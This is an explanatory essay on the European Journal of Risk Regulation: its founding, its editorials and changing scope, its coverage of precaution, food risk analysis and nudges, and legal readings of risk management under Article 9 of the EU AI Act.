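# The European Journal of Risk Regulation: Its Editorial Aims and Its Treatment of Artificial Intelligence as a Regulated Risk

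## What the journal is and what its editors say it is for

The *European Journal of Risk Regulation* (EJRR) is a peer-reviewed quarterly about risk regulation, the law and policy intended to reduce the chance or severity of harm to people, society or the environment. It covers chemicals, medicines, food, tobacco, financial products and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the law it covers comes from the European Union.

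Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law at the business school HEC Paris, founded the journal. He announced it in December 2009 with a call for papers, *A New Journal ("European Journal of Risk Regulation")*, which gave authors until 30 January to submit work for a first issue in spring 2010. The early call probably explains why the journal's website dates it from 2009, although Volume 1 came out in 2010. The first publisher was Lexxion, a Berlin publisher of specialist reviews on subjects such as state aid and food law. A year's subscription cost €348 for four issues of about 70 pages each.

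The founding boards included both professors and practitioners of risk law. The practitioners included the heads of the legal offices at the EU's food safety, chemicals and medicines agencies, a member of the European Commission's Legal Service, partners in law firms and, from a regulated industry, the head of the Brussels office of VCI, the German chemical industry's association.

Cambridge University Press took the journal over in January 2017 and now owns, manages and publishes it, according to *About this journal* on its website. It offers every author open access, covering the cost through agreements with universities, charging authors who have outside funding, or waiving the fee. Alemanno is still editor-in-chief, according to his HEC Paris profile. Cambridge University Press's *Editorial board* page lists six deputy editors-in-chief and a managing editor, Cliff Wirajendi, who was the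 journal's executive editor at Lexxion. The agency lawyers and the industry representative have left the boards. University academics hold nearly all the places, though a few practitioners remain, including officials of the Court of Justice of the EU and the Commission. The editors still advertise the journal as a link between scholars and practitioners, but practitioners are less well represented on its boards than they were.

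Each issue combines research articles with shorter reports, notes on court judgments and book reviews. In 2013 standing correspondents supplied the reports under nine headings, from nanotechnology to lifestyle risks. In *The Past, Present and Future of Risk Regulation*, Alemanno (2017) wrote that the journal has this mix because the articles attract citations and so help its rankings, while the reports serve teachers and keep practitioners up to date.

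### Hazard, risk, uncertainty and the AI Act

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Bleach under a kitchen sink is a hazard; the size of the risk depends on whether a child can reach the bottle and what a mouthful would do. Uncertainty means that nobody knows the probability or nature of a harm well enough to quantify it. An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires from decades of claims, but a regulator assessing a new nanomaterial may have no comparable record, and so little basis for applying a rule that weighs probability against severity. Much of the argument in this field is about what authorities may do in that situation.

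Lawyers in the field also separate risk assessment from risk management. In assessment, the scientific part, experts identify the hazard, work out how harm varies with exposure, find out how exposed people are, and combine the results into an estimate. In management, officials and legislators decide whether to ban the product, limit it, label it or leave it alone. They may consider costs, alternatives and public values as well as the science. Assessment, management and communication about the risk together make up risk analysis. Under EU food law, the European Food Safety Authority assesses risks, and the Commission and the member states decide how to manage them. The division is less clean in practice, because assessors also make choices that science alone does not settle, such as which harms to count and how wide a safety margin to leave.

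The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies this vocabulary to software. The EU amended it in 2026. Commentators usually describe it as a scheme of four tiers, which depend mostly on what a system is for. The Act bans practices of unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or rate people's creditworthiness, on the market only if they meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency duties, so that people can learn, for example, that they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. For minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, the Act adds no specific requirements. Separate rules, which depend on what a model can do, cover general-purpose AI models. These models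 can perform many different tasks and include the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers must document them, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act treats the most capable models as sources of systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, and their providers must also test them, reduce the dangers they find and report serious incidents.

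### The editorials of 2010 and 2017

Alemanno (2010), in *The Birth of the European Journal of Risk Regulation*, defined risk regulation as the large body of law that seeks to reduce the risks of harm to individuals and society from every kind of threat, "whether industrial or natural, voluntary or involuntary". This covers chemical spills and volcanic eruptions, and also smoking and drinking, where people expose themselves to the harm. The definition does not specify how a regulator should measure a risk or how much evidence is enough to act on, so it is compatible with almost any view on precaution.

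In the same editorial, Alemanno wrote that risk regulation is arguably the most important and widespread part of the law of the EU's internal market, and that its success abroad helps to make the EU a "de facto global regulator". The usual explanation for such influence is commercial. A manufacturer outside the EU that wants to sell there has to follow EU rules, and may find it cheaper to make one product for every market than to run two production lines. Foreign governments may also copy the rules. Alemanno concluded that risk regulation offers a new way to study European integration, which made the journal relevant to readers with no special interest in chemicals or cosmetics.

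The claim about the EU as global regulator is plausible for some products, but it came from an editor introducing a new journal, who had every reason to stress the importance of his subject, so his "arguably" should be kept. The sentence appeared on the back cover of the first issue and still opened the description of the journal in the third issue of 2011. By 2013 the editors had removed it, though they kept the more modest point that the government of risks to health and safety is the most important form of regulation in the internal market.

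By the first Cambridge issue, in March 2017, the editor-in-chief, Alemanno, was worried about "post-truth" politics. Oxford Dictionaries had made "post-truth" its word of the year for 2016, after political campaigns in the United States and Britain that he thought had succeeded despite or because of their loose relationship with the facts. He saw a direct threat to his field, because decisions about risk need a factual basis and people were now systematically questioning that basis and manipulating it for political ends. He thought politicians would have to take the decisive action against false narratives, but that researchers had a duty to contribute too.

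Alemanno asked them to cross the boundaries between law, sociology, political science, risk analysis, economics, psychology and the applied behavioural sciences, and to leave the "ivory tower" by bringing their research agendas closer to what society needs. He presented all this as the mission the journal had pursued since 2010. He was right about crossing disciplines, since the 2009 call already described a "truly multi-disciplinary journal". The public defence of evidence is harder to find in the founding texts, which promised a balance between practitioners, who were busy drafting rules and advising industry, and scholars with more theoretical interests. Serving practitioners and serving society can overlap, but a lawyer who advises a chemicals firm and a citizen who lives near its plant need different things from a journal.

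The March 2017 issue also shows that the editors had no settled definition of risk regulation research. Beside research articles on review clauses in EU legislation and on liability for nanotechnology, it carried 20 short essays by members of the editorial board. Alemanno had asked them how they came to the field, how they would define it, and where it should go next. The titles on the cover suggest that their answers differed widely from the start. Ellen Vos of Maastricht University wrote "Three Decades of EU Risk Regulation Research", which treats the field as a body of work about one political system, with its own history. Amandine Garde of the University of Liverpool wrote "Lifestyle Risks and Obesity Regulation", where the harm comes from products that people buy and enjoy every day. Nicolas de Sadeleer of Saint-Louis University in Brussels wrote "The Risk of Risk Analysis", which presents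 the field's own method as a possible source of danger. That title is in slight tension with the issue's opening defence of the factual basis of policy, but someone can reject invented facts and still doubt that expert estimates of risk are as neutral as they look.

### How the statement of scope changed

The editors also print a short description of what the journal covers, on the cover or just inside it. They have rewritten it several times since 2010, changing the content more than the tone.

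| Period | Risks and fields named | Wording on technology | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2011 | Chemicals, medicines, food, cosmetics, medical devices, pollution, climate change, public health | Nanomaterials only | Mainly EU law |
| 2012–2015 | Chemicals, food, medicines, finance, insurance, nutrition, alcohol, tobacco, terrorism | "risks emerging from technology" | Mainly EU law and policy |
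| 2017–2018 | Health, safety and the environment; medicines, food, consumer products, finance, natural disasters, terrorism | "technology-related risks" | Europe and beyond |
| 2019 to the present | As in 2017–2018, with privacy added | "new technologies", at the head of the list | Global |

The journal's description included technology as a general category by the September 2012 issue and finance by the first issue of 2013, a few years after the banking crisis. The 2013 version also widened the idea of regulation to include self-regulation and "nudges", which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without forbidding anything. It did not mention the environment separately, although the first list had included pollution and climate change. Yet the same issue contained reports on biofuels and on industrial pollutants in food, so authors evidently did not feel limited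 by the description. Lexxion was still printing this text in 2015, and the environment was added back when the journal moved to Cambridge.

Between the December 2018 issue and the next, in March 2019, the journal's stated subject changed from risks to "individuals' health, safety and the environment" to risks to "citizens' health, safety, privacy and the environment". The editors gave no reason for adding privacy, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which had begun to apply in May 2018, may have had something to do with it. The addition matters because harm to privacy is difficult to measure. Toxicologists can estimate how many people a given dose of a chemical will make ill, but a loss of privacy is partly a breach of a right, and its severity is much harder to quantify. The AI Act raises the same difficulty because it is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as health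 and safety.

None of these descriptions mentions artificial intelligence, and neither does the one on the journal's home page. The journal was nonetheless publishing articles on AI by December 2018, when it ran one by Anne Gerdes on the ethical design of AI systems. The phrase "new technologies" first appears in the March 2019 issue, which also contained a symposium on disruptive technology with Miriam Buiten's "Towards Intelligent Regulation of Artificial Intelligence". The editors had not changed their description again by December 2023, when the journal published Sébastien Fassiaux on consumer autonomy and the EU's regulation of AI. They seem to have treated AI as one new technology among others, whereas they named nanomaterials in their first list.

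Four themes run through the journal's volumes, but the editors' descriptions of the journal give them very unequal attention. Risk analysis comes closest to being a stated aim. The editors listed it among the journal's disciplines in 2010 and 2013, and from 2017 they named risk analysts among the people they wanted to bring together, until they rewrote the description in 2019 and dropped them. Behavioural insights, or findings on how people really decide, appeared as cognitive psychology in 2010, then as nudges, and then as one of the disciplines in the 2017 editorial, but the present description leaves them out. Better regulation, the Commission's set of procedures for preparing and reviewing law, was never a declared aim, but it had a regular place in the journal because regulatory impact assessment was one of the headings under which correspondents reported. The precautionary principle,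 which lets authorities act against a serious possible harm before science has settled whether it is real, appears in no version of the description. The closest the editors come to it is a question they have asked since 2019, about which responses regulators should offer "in times of uncertainty and societal contestation".

The editors described the journal's scope to invite submissions, and then had to choose from what they received. The description therefore does not show that the journal neglects precaution or that it once had an editorial position in favour of nudging. Under the terms in the 2013 issue, the editors accepted each contribution on the understanding that its author was responsible for the opinions in it. The cover of that issue listed nudges among the innovative forms of regulation, and its first article was "Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice".

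## What its issues show on precaution, better regulation, risk analysis and behaviour

### Precaution

The journal had published arguments about the precautionary principle by its second volume. The principle may allow regulators to act before the science is settled, but they still have to decide how much suspicion of harm is enough. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2015) reported that the principle has no universally accepted definition and that versions differ mainly in how much scientific uncertainty could prompt action. Most experts agreed that the principle does not require a ban or a reversal of the burden of proof, but they disagreed about how to decide when to use it.

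In chemicals law the dispute was often about whether a regulator should ban a substance because it can cause harm (hazard) or first work out how likely the harm is (risk). Alemanno's *Editorial* (2010) introduced an article in which three lawyers at Sidley Austin, a firm that litigated risk cases before the EU courts, criticised the growing number of EU rules based on hazard alone. A year later the journal held a symposium on the question. Alemanno's *Editorial* (2011) summarised the opening article, in which Ragnar Lofstedt of King's College London described European regulators as gradually moving from risk towards hazard. Academics, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament replied. A hazard rule is quicker to apply when nobody knows who is exposed to a substance, but it can remove products that people could use safely.

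Vecchione (2011), in *Science for the Environment*, approached precaution through statistics. A scientist who tests a new chemical usually starts from the assumption, called the null hypothesis, that it is no more toxic than the one already in use. She rejects this assumption only if the data would be very surprising if it were true. She may raise a false alarm about a harmless chemical or miss a harmful one. By convention, she limits the rate of false alarms to 5 per cent, and the rate of misses then depends largely on the size of the study. If a chemical doubles the share of animals that develop tumours from 10 to 20 per cent, a study of 50 exposed and 50 unexposed animals would miss the effect more than two times in three. A regulator who reads "no significant effect" as "safe" therefore runs a large risk of overlooking such harm, perhaps without knowing it.

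Vecchione argued that policy designed to avoid one type of error may make others more likely and so endanger the public, even when experts have properly informed it. She proposed treating the burden of proof as a "burden of uncertainty". On this view, a legislator who shifts the burden decides both who must supply the evidence and whether it leans towards caution, which depends on how scientists construct it. Some of the work she cites concerns equivalence tests, in which a chemical counts as harmful until the data show that its effect is smaller than a set margin. A small, noisy study therefore hurts the manufacturer, whereas it helps under the usual test, where the chemical counts as harmless until the data show otherwise. So a law could make manufacturers prove safety and still be lenient, if it accepted the usual test as proof. An equivalence test also requires someone to choose the margin,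 because statistics cannot determine it.

In April 2010 aviation authorities had to make this kind of choice within hours. The Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted on the 14th, and the wind carried its ash across Europe. Alemanno (2010), in *The European Volcanic Ash Crisis*, wrote that the six-day closure of airspace led to more than 100,000 cancelled flights and left about ten million passengers unable to travel. He was stranded in Washington himself, and soon after he got out he wrote a report for the journal, *The European Regulatory Response to the Volcanic Ash Crisis* (2010).

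An advisory centre in London forecast where the ash would go, and national authorities decided whether to close their airspace. At the peak, on 17 and 18 April, 17 EU states had closed theirs completely. International guidance was for pilots to avoid ash at any concentration, because nobody had agreed how much an engine could tolerate. A forecast of thin ash therefore had the same effect as a forecast of thick ash. Five days into the crisis, regulators moved to a limit of 2,000 micrograms per cubic metre (the journal printed milligrams, evidently a mistake). Alemanno asked how to explain the shift, whether regulators had overreacted, and how far they had managed the perceived risk instead of the actual one. The most immediate lesson he drew was institutional, namely that the EU had no integrated airspace.

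The speed of the change suggests that the limit was zero because measurements were missing, and that there was little evidence that thin ash brings aircraft down. That does not make the closure a mistake, because ash had stopped all four engines of a British Airways jumbo jet in 1982 and the authorities did not know what concentration was dangerous. The lack of an agreed limit before the eruption is harder to excuse, because specialists had held an international symposium on ash and aviation safety in 1991.

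### Better regulation

The Commission's better regulation procedures, chiefly impact assessment, consultation and evaluation, require officials to assess a law's likely effects before proposing it and its actual effects some years later. The Commission made better regulation a top priority in 2015, according to the European Court of Auditors. In 2016 it signed an agreement on better law-making with the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

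Alemanno (2015), in *How Much Better is Better Regulation?*, examined the Commission's 2015 package of reforms. The Commission extended its impact assessments, renewed its consultation procedures and added new bodies, including a board to check the quality of the assessments. It also wanted Parliament and the Council to assess the effects of substantial changes they made to its proposals, because those changes could become law without any assessment. According to Commission figures cited by Alemanno, the Commission produced over 700 impact assessments between 2007 and 2014, while Parliament assessed around 20 of its amendments and the Council assessed none.

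Alemanno thought the aim legitimate, but he seriously doubted that the reform respected the separation of powers and the "institutional balance", the rule that each EU institution must keep to the powers the treaties give it. If Parliament has to defend an amendment by a method that the Commission designed, the Commission gains some influence over a legislature that is free to disagree with it. Alemanno also noted that 72 per cent of EU laws passed at first reading, largely thanks to informal talks between the three institutions. In practice, a duty to stop and assess each substantial amendment could slow those talks or become a formality.

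One of the cases he cites, *Afton Chemical* (2010), shows that better regulation and precaution can conflict. Legislators had set a limit on a metallic fuel additive, and its manufacturer complained that the limit went against the Commission's impact assessment. The Court of Justice upheld the limit because the assessment did not bind Parliament or the Council, and it accepted precaution as a justification.

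Politicians have given less attention to the procedures for reviewing existing laws. Many EU laws contain a review clause, which obliges the Commission to examine how the law is working by a certain date. Weber, Edwards and Huber (2017), in *EU Review Clauses in Need of Review?*, studied the clauses in legislation since 2004 and found that legislators used them in every policy area, but inconsistently and in confusing language. Some clauses call for a review, some for a report or an evaluation, and some combine two of these terms. A report may only list which member states have put a directive into national law, whereas an evaluation under the Commission's guidelines must assess whether the law worked, what it cost and whether it is still needed. If the clause is vague, the Commission can satisfy it with such a report.

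Weber and Edwards worked at the Court of Auditors and Huber at Parliament's research service, and both institutions scrutinise the Commission. They therefore knew the material through their work and had a professional interest in clearer duties, though they wrote in a personal capacity. Their finding matters especially for precautionary laws. People usually defend acting before the science has settled by saying that authorities will review the law once it has, but that defence is weak if the law does not say clearly what the review involves.

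### Risk analysis

The EU has tried harder in food law than in any other field to keep risk assessment separate from risk management. The regulator must then decide how far a decision may depart from the science, and how openly. *The Role of Risk Analysis in EU Food Governance* (El Gemayel, 2024), printed in the journal's first issue of 2025, reviews the law and the literature on this.

Under the General Food Law of 2002, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives a scientific opinion, which should be independent, objective and transparent. The Commission then bases its decision on that opinion and on "other factors legitimate to the matter under consideration". These can be economic, ethical, environmental or traditional, and the law does not specify how much weight they may carry. EFSA's opinions are not binding, although some food laws require the Commission to explain a decision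 that goes against one. El Gemayel calls this model "decisionist", a term she takes from Erik Millstone, a scholar of science policy. In the rival "technocratic" model, science alone informs the decision. The decisionist model's advantage is that it reflects how rarely science settles a policy, but it also lets officials cite "sound science" for a choice they made on other grounds.

Her main example is the weedkiller glyphosate. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classed it as probably carcinogenic to humans, while EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to be. The EU renewed glyphosate's approval in 2017, amid a citizens' petition for a ban. Legislators responded in 2019 with a Transparency Regulation, which made EFSA publish the industry studies it receives. El Gemayel objects that this made only the assessment more open, and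 not the Commission's reasoning about what to do. When the approval came up again in 2023, the Commission said on its website that it was "legally obliged to take account of" EFSA's conclusion, without adding that it was free to decide otherwise.

El Gemayel suspects economic and political influence, but she raises it mostly through questions and concedes that industry's part in such decisions "remains poorly substantiated". IARC and EFSA also looked at partly different evidence, which explains at least some of their disagreement over glyphosate. EFSA based its conclusion on the active ingredient, while IARC also considered the commercial mixtures that farmers spray. An error weakens her second example, the nitrates and nitrites in cured meat. She writes that IARC puts them in its highest category, for proven causes of cancer, but IARC put processed meat there. It placed nitrate and nitrite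 one category lower, when swallowed under conditions that form certain compounds in the body.

El Gemayel's remedies do not depend on these examples. She wants EFSA to review all the available studies by a method fixed in advance, so that minority findings are harder to drop, although she admits that such reviews are slow. She also proposes a second authority to publish non-binding opinions on the economic, social and ethical factors, as EFSA does on the science. The Commission would then have to weigh two public documents. She raises the objections herself that economic interests are hard to separate from a process that is political anyway, and that another unelected adviser might make it even less clear who is responsible. She replies that a written record would make decisions easier to trace.

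Impact assessments already do something similar for major legislation. But Alemanno noted in 2015 that the Commission rarely made formal ones for its implementing acts, the kind of measure it uses to renew a pesticide's approval, so her proposal would fill a gap.

### Behavioural insights

A regulator can use behavioural insights to steer the public, and a critic can use them to judge the regulator.

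Alemanno's *Editorial* (2012) introduced the journal's symposium on *Nudge*, the 2008 book in which the economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein rejected the assumption that people always choose well. They wanted public authorities to guide people towards their own long-term interests, much as a canteen does when it puts fruit at eye level and cake at the back. Governments in Britain and the United States were trying the idea out, and Alemanno called it "fashionable, yet controversial". Adam Burgess, a critic of the idea, wrote the opening essay, which assessed the British government's use of nudges against unhealthy habits. Four more essays took up the debate. Nudges appeal to regulators because they cost little, but some work best on people who do not notice them and are therefore poorly placed to object.

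In the same issue as El Gemayel's article, Monaco (2024) applied the same psychology to the people who write the rules, in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases in the Choice of Risk Triggers*. A risk trigger is the feature of a product that brings it under a strict regime, here authorisation before sale. Monaco identified two in EU food law, novelty and unnaturalness. A food is "novel" if people in the EU did not eat it to a significant degree before 15 May 1997, which includes insects that people elsewhere have eaten for generations. Traditional foods from outside the EU can use a quicker procedure, but only if they come from farming, hunting, fishing or gathering, so meat grown from cells could not qualify even with a long record of safe use abroad. An organism counts as genetically modified if someone has altered its genes in a way that does not occur naturally, regardless of what the alteration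 does.

Monaco then compared these triggers with research on consumers. People judge food partly by mental shortcuts. Disgust at insects makes them think a product is less safe, and a belief that natural means healthy makes gene editing seem more threatening than bacteria. The legal triggers closely match these reactions. He concluded that the rules tend to rest on prejudice, and that legislators should choose triggers based on the product's properties, as Australia and New Zealand partly do.

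The rules do match the bias, but that does not show that bias produced them. Novelty is also a rough sign of uncertainty, because a food that nobody has eaten has no safety record. In *Confédération paysanne*, the 2018 case that Monaco criticises, the Court of Justice refused to give new gene-editing techniques the exemption that EU law gives to older ways of causing mutations, such as irradiating seeds. One of its reasons was that the older methods had a long record of safe use. Many plant scientists thought the Court too cautious, but its caution need not have come from disgust. Monaco's criticism of the 1997 date is stronger, since evidence from people eating insects in Thailand is about as useful to a toxicologist as evidence from France. He also has evidence that politics can override risk assessment. Member states' votes on genetically modified crops almost always follow their prior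 positions, whatever EFSA has found, and Italy banned cultivated meat before anyone had applied to sell it in the EU.

El Gemayel and Monaco both see politics as a weak point in food law, but they fear opposite errors. El Gemayel fears that the desire to please industry lets harmful products through, while Monaco fears that the desire to please a nervous public keeps safe ones out. Both could be right, since their concerns may apply to different products.

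### From nanomaterials to automated regulators

Nanotechnology was an early case in the journal of a technology that changed faster than the rules. According to the 2010 *Editorial*, the journal's correspondent Nico Jaspers described the regulators' dilemma that year as having to ensure that applications were safe without being able to say exactly what nanotechnology was. In the March 2017 issue, Karina Hester and three colleagues examined what manufacturers might owe under the EU's Environmental Liability Directive, which makes polluters pay to prevent and repair environmental damage. They stressed that the industry's future depended on whether insurers would cover the risk. Scientific uncertainty costs the business money when insurers have no past claims on which to base their prices.

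Data protection moved the discussion away from physical harm. In 2018 the journal published Claudia Quelle's article on the risk-based approach in the General Data Protection Regulation, under which organisations must fit their safeguards to the likelihood and severity of the risk to people's "rights and freedoms". An employer that secretly logs its workers' keystrokes may injure nobody, but it must still rate the severity of what it does. The Regulation also departs from the food model, in which EFSA was set up to keep risk assessment separate from decisions about what to do. Under the Regulation, the organisation that wants to use the data does both, and it has to consult the data protection authority only if a high risk would remain after its safeguards.

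By 2025 the European Journal of Risk Regulation was covering regulators' own use of software. Its *Special Issue on Charting the Landscape of Automation of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) includes articles on artificial intelligence and administrative discretion, large language models in administrative decisions, and automated decisions in financial law. Ten of the issue's 20 articles have titles about data, digital technology or AI, and two are about food. One special issue and a few articles chosen to illustrate a theme cannot establish a trend, which would require a count of the journal's articles by subject for each year.

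When an authority uses AI as a tool, the older arguments apply to the authority itself. Where a law gives officials discretion, they can fit a decision to the case in front of them, but a system trained on past decisions will tend to repeat them, including the bad ones. If EFSA let a language model summarise the studies on a pesticide for a risk assessment, the model's handling of minority findings would matter as much as the scientific panel's does now, and it would be harder to question. The officials who received the summary would also have to avoid trusting it too much.

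## Legal readings of the AI Act as risk management

Several of the journal's authors have read the AI Act as lawyers read any statute, to work out what it obliges people to do. Lawyers do this by looking at a provision's wording, its place among the other provisions, its purpose and its drafting history. Some authors also compare the result with outside principles such as proportionality, the EU law requirement that a measure go no further than its aim needs. This comparison can show whether a duty the Act places on a company is a sensible response to the risk.

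Most of the argument is about Article 9, which requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to run a risk management system. The Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and human oversight, will not remove every danger, so Article 9 requires the provider to look for the dangers that are left and reduce them. Whatever remains after the provider's protective measures is the residual risk, which the provider has to judge "acceptable", a term the Act does not define.

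### The loop in Article 9

Schuett (2023), in *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpreted the Commission's draft of April 2021 while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating. The draft did not specify who had to set up the risk management system, but he concluded that providers did, based on the list of their duties in Article 16. He also concluded that a provider needed to carry out the process at least once during development and again before release, because the draft required it to run through a system's "entire lifecycle". He thought a provider could not decide what was acceptable by its own appetite for risk, because the Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Where the draft left terms undefined, he borrowed definitions from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards.

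On Schuett's reading, the provider first identifies the hazards, then estimates the probability and severity of each harm, and then evaluates whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the provider has to reduce it, starting with the design. Schuett's example is a language model that produces abusive text. The provider could retrain the model, add a filter if retraining is not enough, and finally inform and train users. It then estimates the risk again and repeats the process until the residual risk is acceptable.

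If no measure achieves that, Schuett wrote, the provider must stop developing and deploying the system. Neither the draft nor the final version of Article 9 includes an explicit duty to stop. A bar on deployment still follows, because a provider may put a high-risk system on the market only if it meets the requirements. A duty to stop development is harder to derive, since a provider could keep working on the system to look for a fix.

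The loop depends on how hard the provider looks for hazards. The draft covered "known and foreseeable" risks. Schuett counted a risk as known if the provider could have learned of it with reasonable effort, for instance from a public database of AI incidents, so that a company could not benefit from failing to look. Foreseeable risks were more difficult because providers need to know when they may stop searching, but a company that has caused serious harm should not escape responsibility by calling it unforeseeable. As a rule of thumb, he proposed that the greater the potential harm, the more effort the provider should put into foreseeing it. The rule is sensible, though a provider has to guess how grave an unidentified harm might be before it can decide how hard to search. In practice, the setting will often indicate how serious the harm could be, since a fault in software that balances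 a power grid can do more damage than one in software that sorts job applications.

Schuett expected few changes to Article 9, but the negotiators changed several of its most important words. The final wording below comes from the consolidated version of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The 2026 amendments did not change it.

| Point | Draft of April 2021 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
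| Risks to identify | "known and foreseeable" | "known and the reasonably foreseeable" |
| Limit on the risks covered | None of this kind | Only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information |
| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Kind of measures | "suitable" | "appropriate and targeted" |
| Residual risk | Acceptable, and communicated to the user | Acceptable |

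The Act now also defines risk by probability and severity, as Schuett had suggested. The Act's phrase "reasonably foreseeable" supports his rule of thumb, because how much effort is reasonable normally depends on how serious the harm could be.

The new limit on the risks covered weakens his argument. Read literally, it excludes from Article 9 any risk that a provider cannot reasonably reduce, including some that ought to keep a system off the market. A provider could argue that the risk management process does not cover a serious defect that cannot be fixed. A court would probably resist this reading, because the system's overall residual risk must still be acceptable and because the Act's purpose is protection. But the drafters did not clearly rule it out, though they could have.

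### How much reduction is enough

In *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that the draft's phrase "as far as possible", seemingly the strictest part of Article 9, would be unworkable and might even make systems less trustworthy. A provider can nearly always run one more test or add one more safeguard, so a duty to do everything possible sets no point at which it can stop.

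They supported this with the history of medical devices, where EU law uses the same phrase. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that let manufacturers consider cost, and the standards body then clarified that manufacturers could not do so in Europe. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where risk reduction should end. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep weighing costs, but in a separate document. This is good evidence that the strict rule encouraged evasion, though it doesn't show how many manufacturers followed the advice.

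In practice, certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible. Fraser and Bello y Villarino expected the same for AI and objected that the phrase means little more than current good practice in the industry. They argued that large technology companies and technical committees would then decide how much risk the public should bear, and gave the example of Google, which announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, out of concern about competition from OpenAI.

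Their alternative was reasonableness, as courts apply it in negligence cases. A court considers how likely and how severe the harm was, what precautions would have cost, and how much they would have reduced the usefulness of the activity. Speed limits take this last factor into account, since a limit of five kilometres an hour would save lives but make cars almost useless. The test can also be stricter than "as far as possible", because the remaining risk of a system with little benefit may be too high even after its provider has done everything it can to reduce it.

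The company that weighs a risk against the burden of precautions also pays for those precautions, so it has a conflict of interest. To address this, Fraser and Bello y Villarino proposed a standard from safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), under which a company may refuse a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Some regulators require a greater disproportion as the risk grows. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought this approach suited AI because some of its possible harms are improbable but very grave. They also wanted affected groups to take part in the judgment and a public authority to guide it.

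The final Act includes only part of what the authors supported. The legislators took "technically feasible" from Parliament's amendments, which the authors had preferred to the Commission's draft. They left out Parliament's requirement that residual risk be "reasonably judged" acceptable, its provision for involving experts and outside stakeholders, and its proposal to weigh measures against a system's benefits. On its own, "technically feasible" is almost as demanding as the phrase it replaced. Article 9 does refer to risks that providers can "reasonably" reduce and to an "appropriate balance" in implementing the requirements, so providers can probably consider cost to some extent, but the text does not mention cost or indicate how much it should count.

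### Bans as precaution and high-risk duties as ALARP

Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, gave a more confident answer and applied it to the whole Act. Safety engineers who use ALARP sort risks into three bands. They rule out intolerable risks, allow those in the middle band only if the operator has met the ALARP standard, and leave the lowest band largely alone. Teichmann matched the Act's bans to the intolerable band, its high-risk duties to the middle band, and everything below them to the lowest. On this reading, the bans also apply the precautionary principle, because legislators forbid a practice before its harm materialises.

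The most useful point in his account is that the residual risk providers may accept should shrink as methods improve, because the Act requires them to take account of the state of the art. A provider may be able to defend leaving some bias in a system while nobody knows how to remove it, but the same bias is no longer acceptable once a reliable method exists.

His claim that the high-risk tier implements ALARP is weaker. Article 9 contains no test of gross disproportion, and the source he cites for the claim is a paper about investment risk. He also treats "as far as possible" as equivalent to ALARP, although the Commission rejected that equivalence for medical devices in 2010. ALARP is a reasonable proposal for how courts should interpret "acceptable", but the legislators did not enact it.

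Several of his references do not match the final Act, which he says he is analysing. He places the transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes in Article 52, but they are in Article 50. He places the public register of high-risk systems in Article 60, which now deals with testing in real-world conditions. Both numbers come from the 2021 draft. He cites recital 14 for the statement that the Act does not go beyond what is necessary, but recital 14 is about biometric data and the statement is in recital 176. He also quotes a rule that training data be "free of errors as far as possible", where the final Article 10 has "to the best extent possible". These mistakes do not undermine his general argument, but readers should check his citations before relying on them.

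The bans also do not appear to be mainly precautionary. Legislators banned social scoring because they objected to the practice itself, not because the science on its harms was unsettled. The same is true of the ban they added in 2026 on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the Act, describes such intimate images as sexual violence, which is a known harm.

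The new ban also fits badly into a risk category where no safeguard is good enough. It applies to systems intended for such images, but it covers a general image generator only if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The provider of a general generator can therefore avoid the ban by managing the risk, and must decide what safeguards are reasonable, much as it does under Article 9.

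### Ebers and "truly risk-based" law

Teichmann found a consistent theory of risk in the Act, but Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, thought that important parts of it were not risk-based. Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia, discloses that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies, supported the research, and states that the views are his own. Its members would gain from lighter duties, which is a reason to check his arguments closely, but not all of his arguments favour industry. He also complains that the Act leaves out some of the most dangerous uses, such as autonomous weapons, and hardly regulates health software that falls just below the high-risk line.

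Ebers set out five features of a truly risk-based law. Such a law weighs risks against benefits, treats technologies with equivalent effects alike (technology neutrality), bases its categories on evidence, imposes burdens in proportion to risk, and adapts when an assessment proves wrong.

He found no general weighing of benefits against risks in the Act. His example is a medical system that nobody can fully explain but that is more accurate than a transparent one. EU medical device law lets a manufacturer argue that the benefit outweighs the risk, but it is unclear whether the AI Act does. On neutrality, he objected that the definition of AI is broad enough to cover predictable, rule-based software, which is then subject to requirements designed for machine learning. This objection is slightly odd, because a law that applies regardless of how software works is neutral in the ordinary sense.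 It is stronger as an objection about proportionality, since predictable software usually poses less risk.

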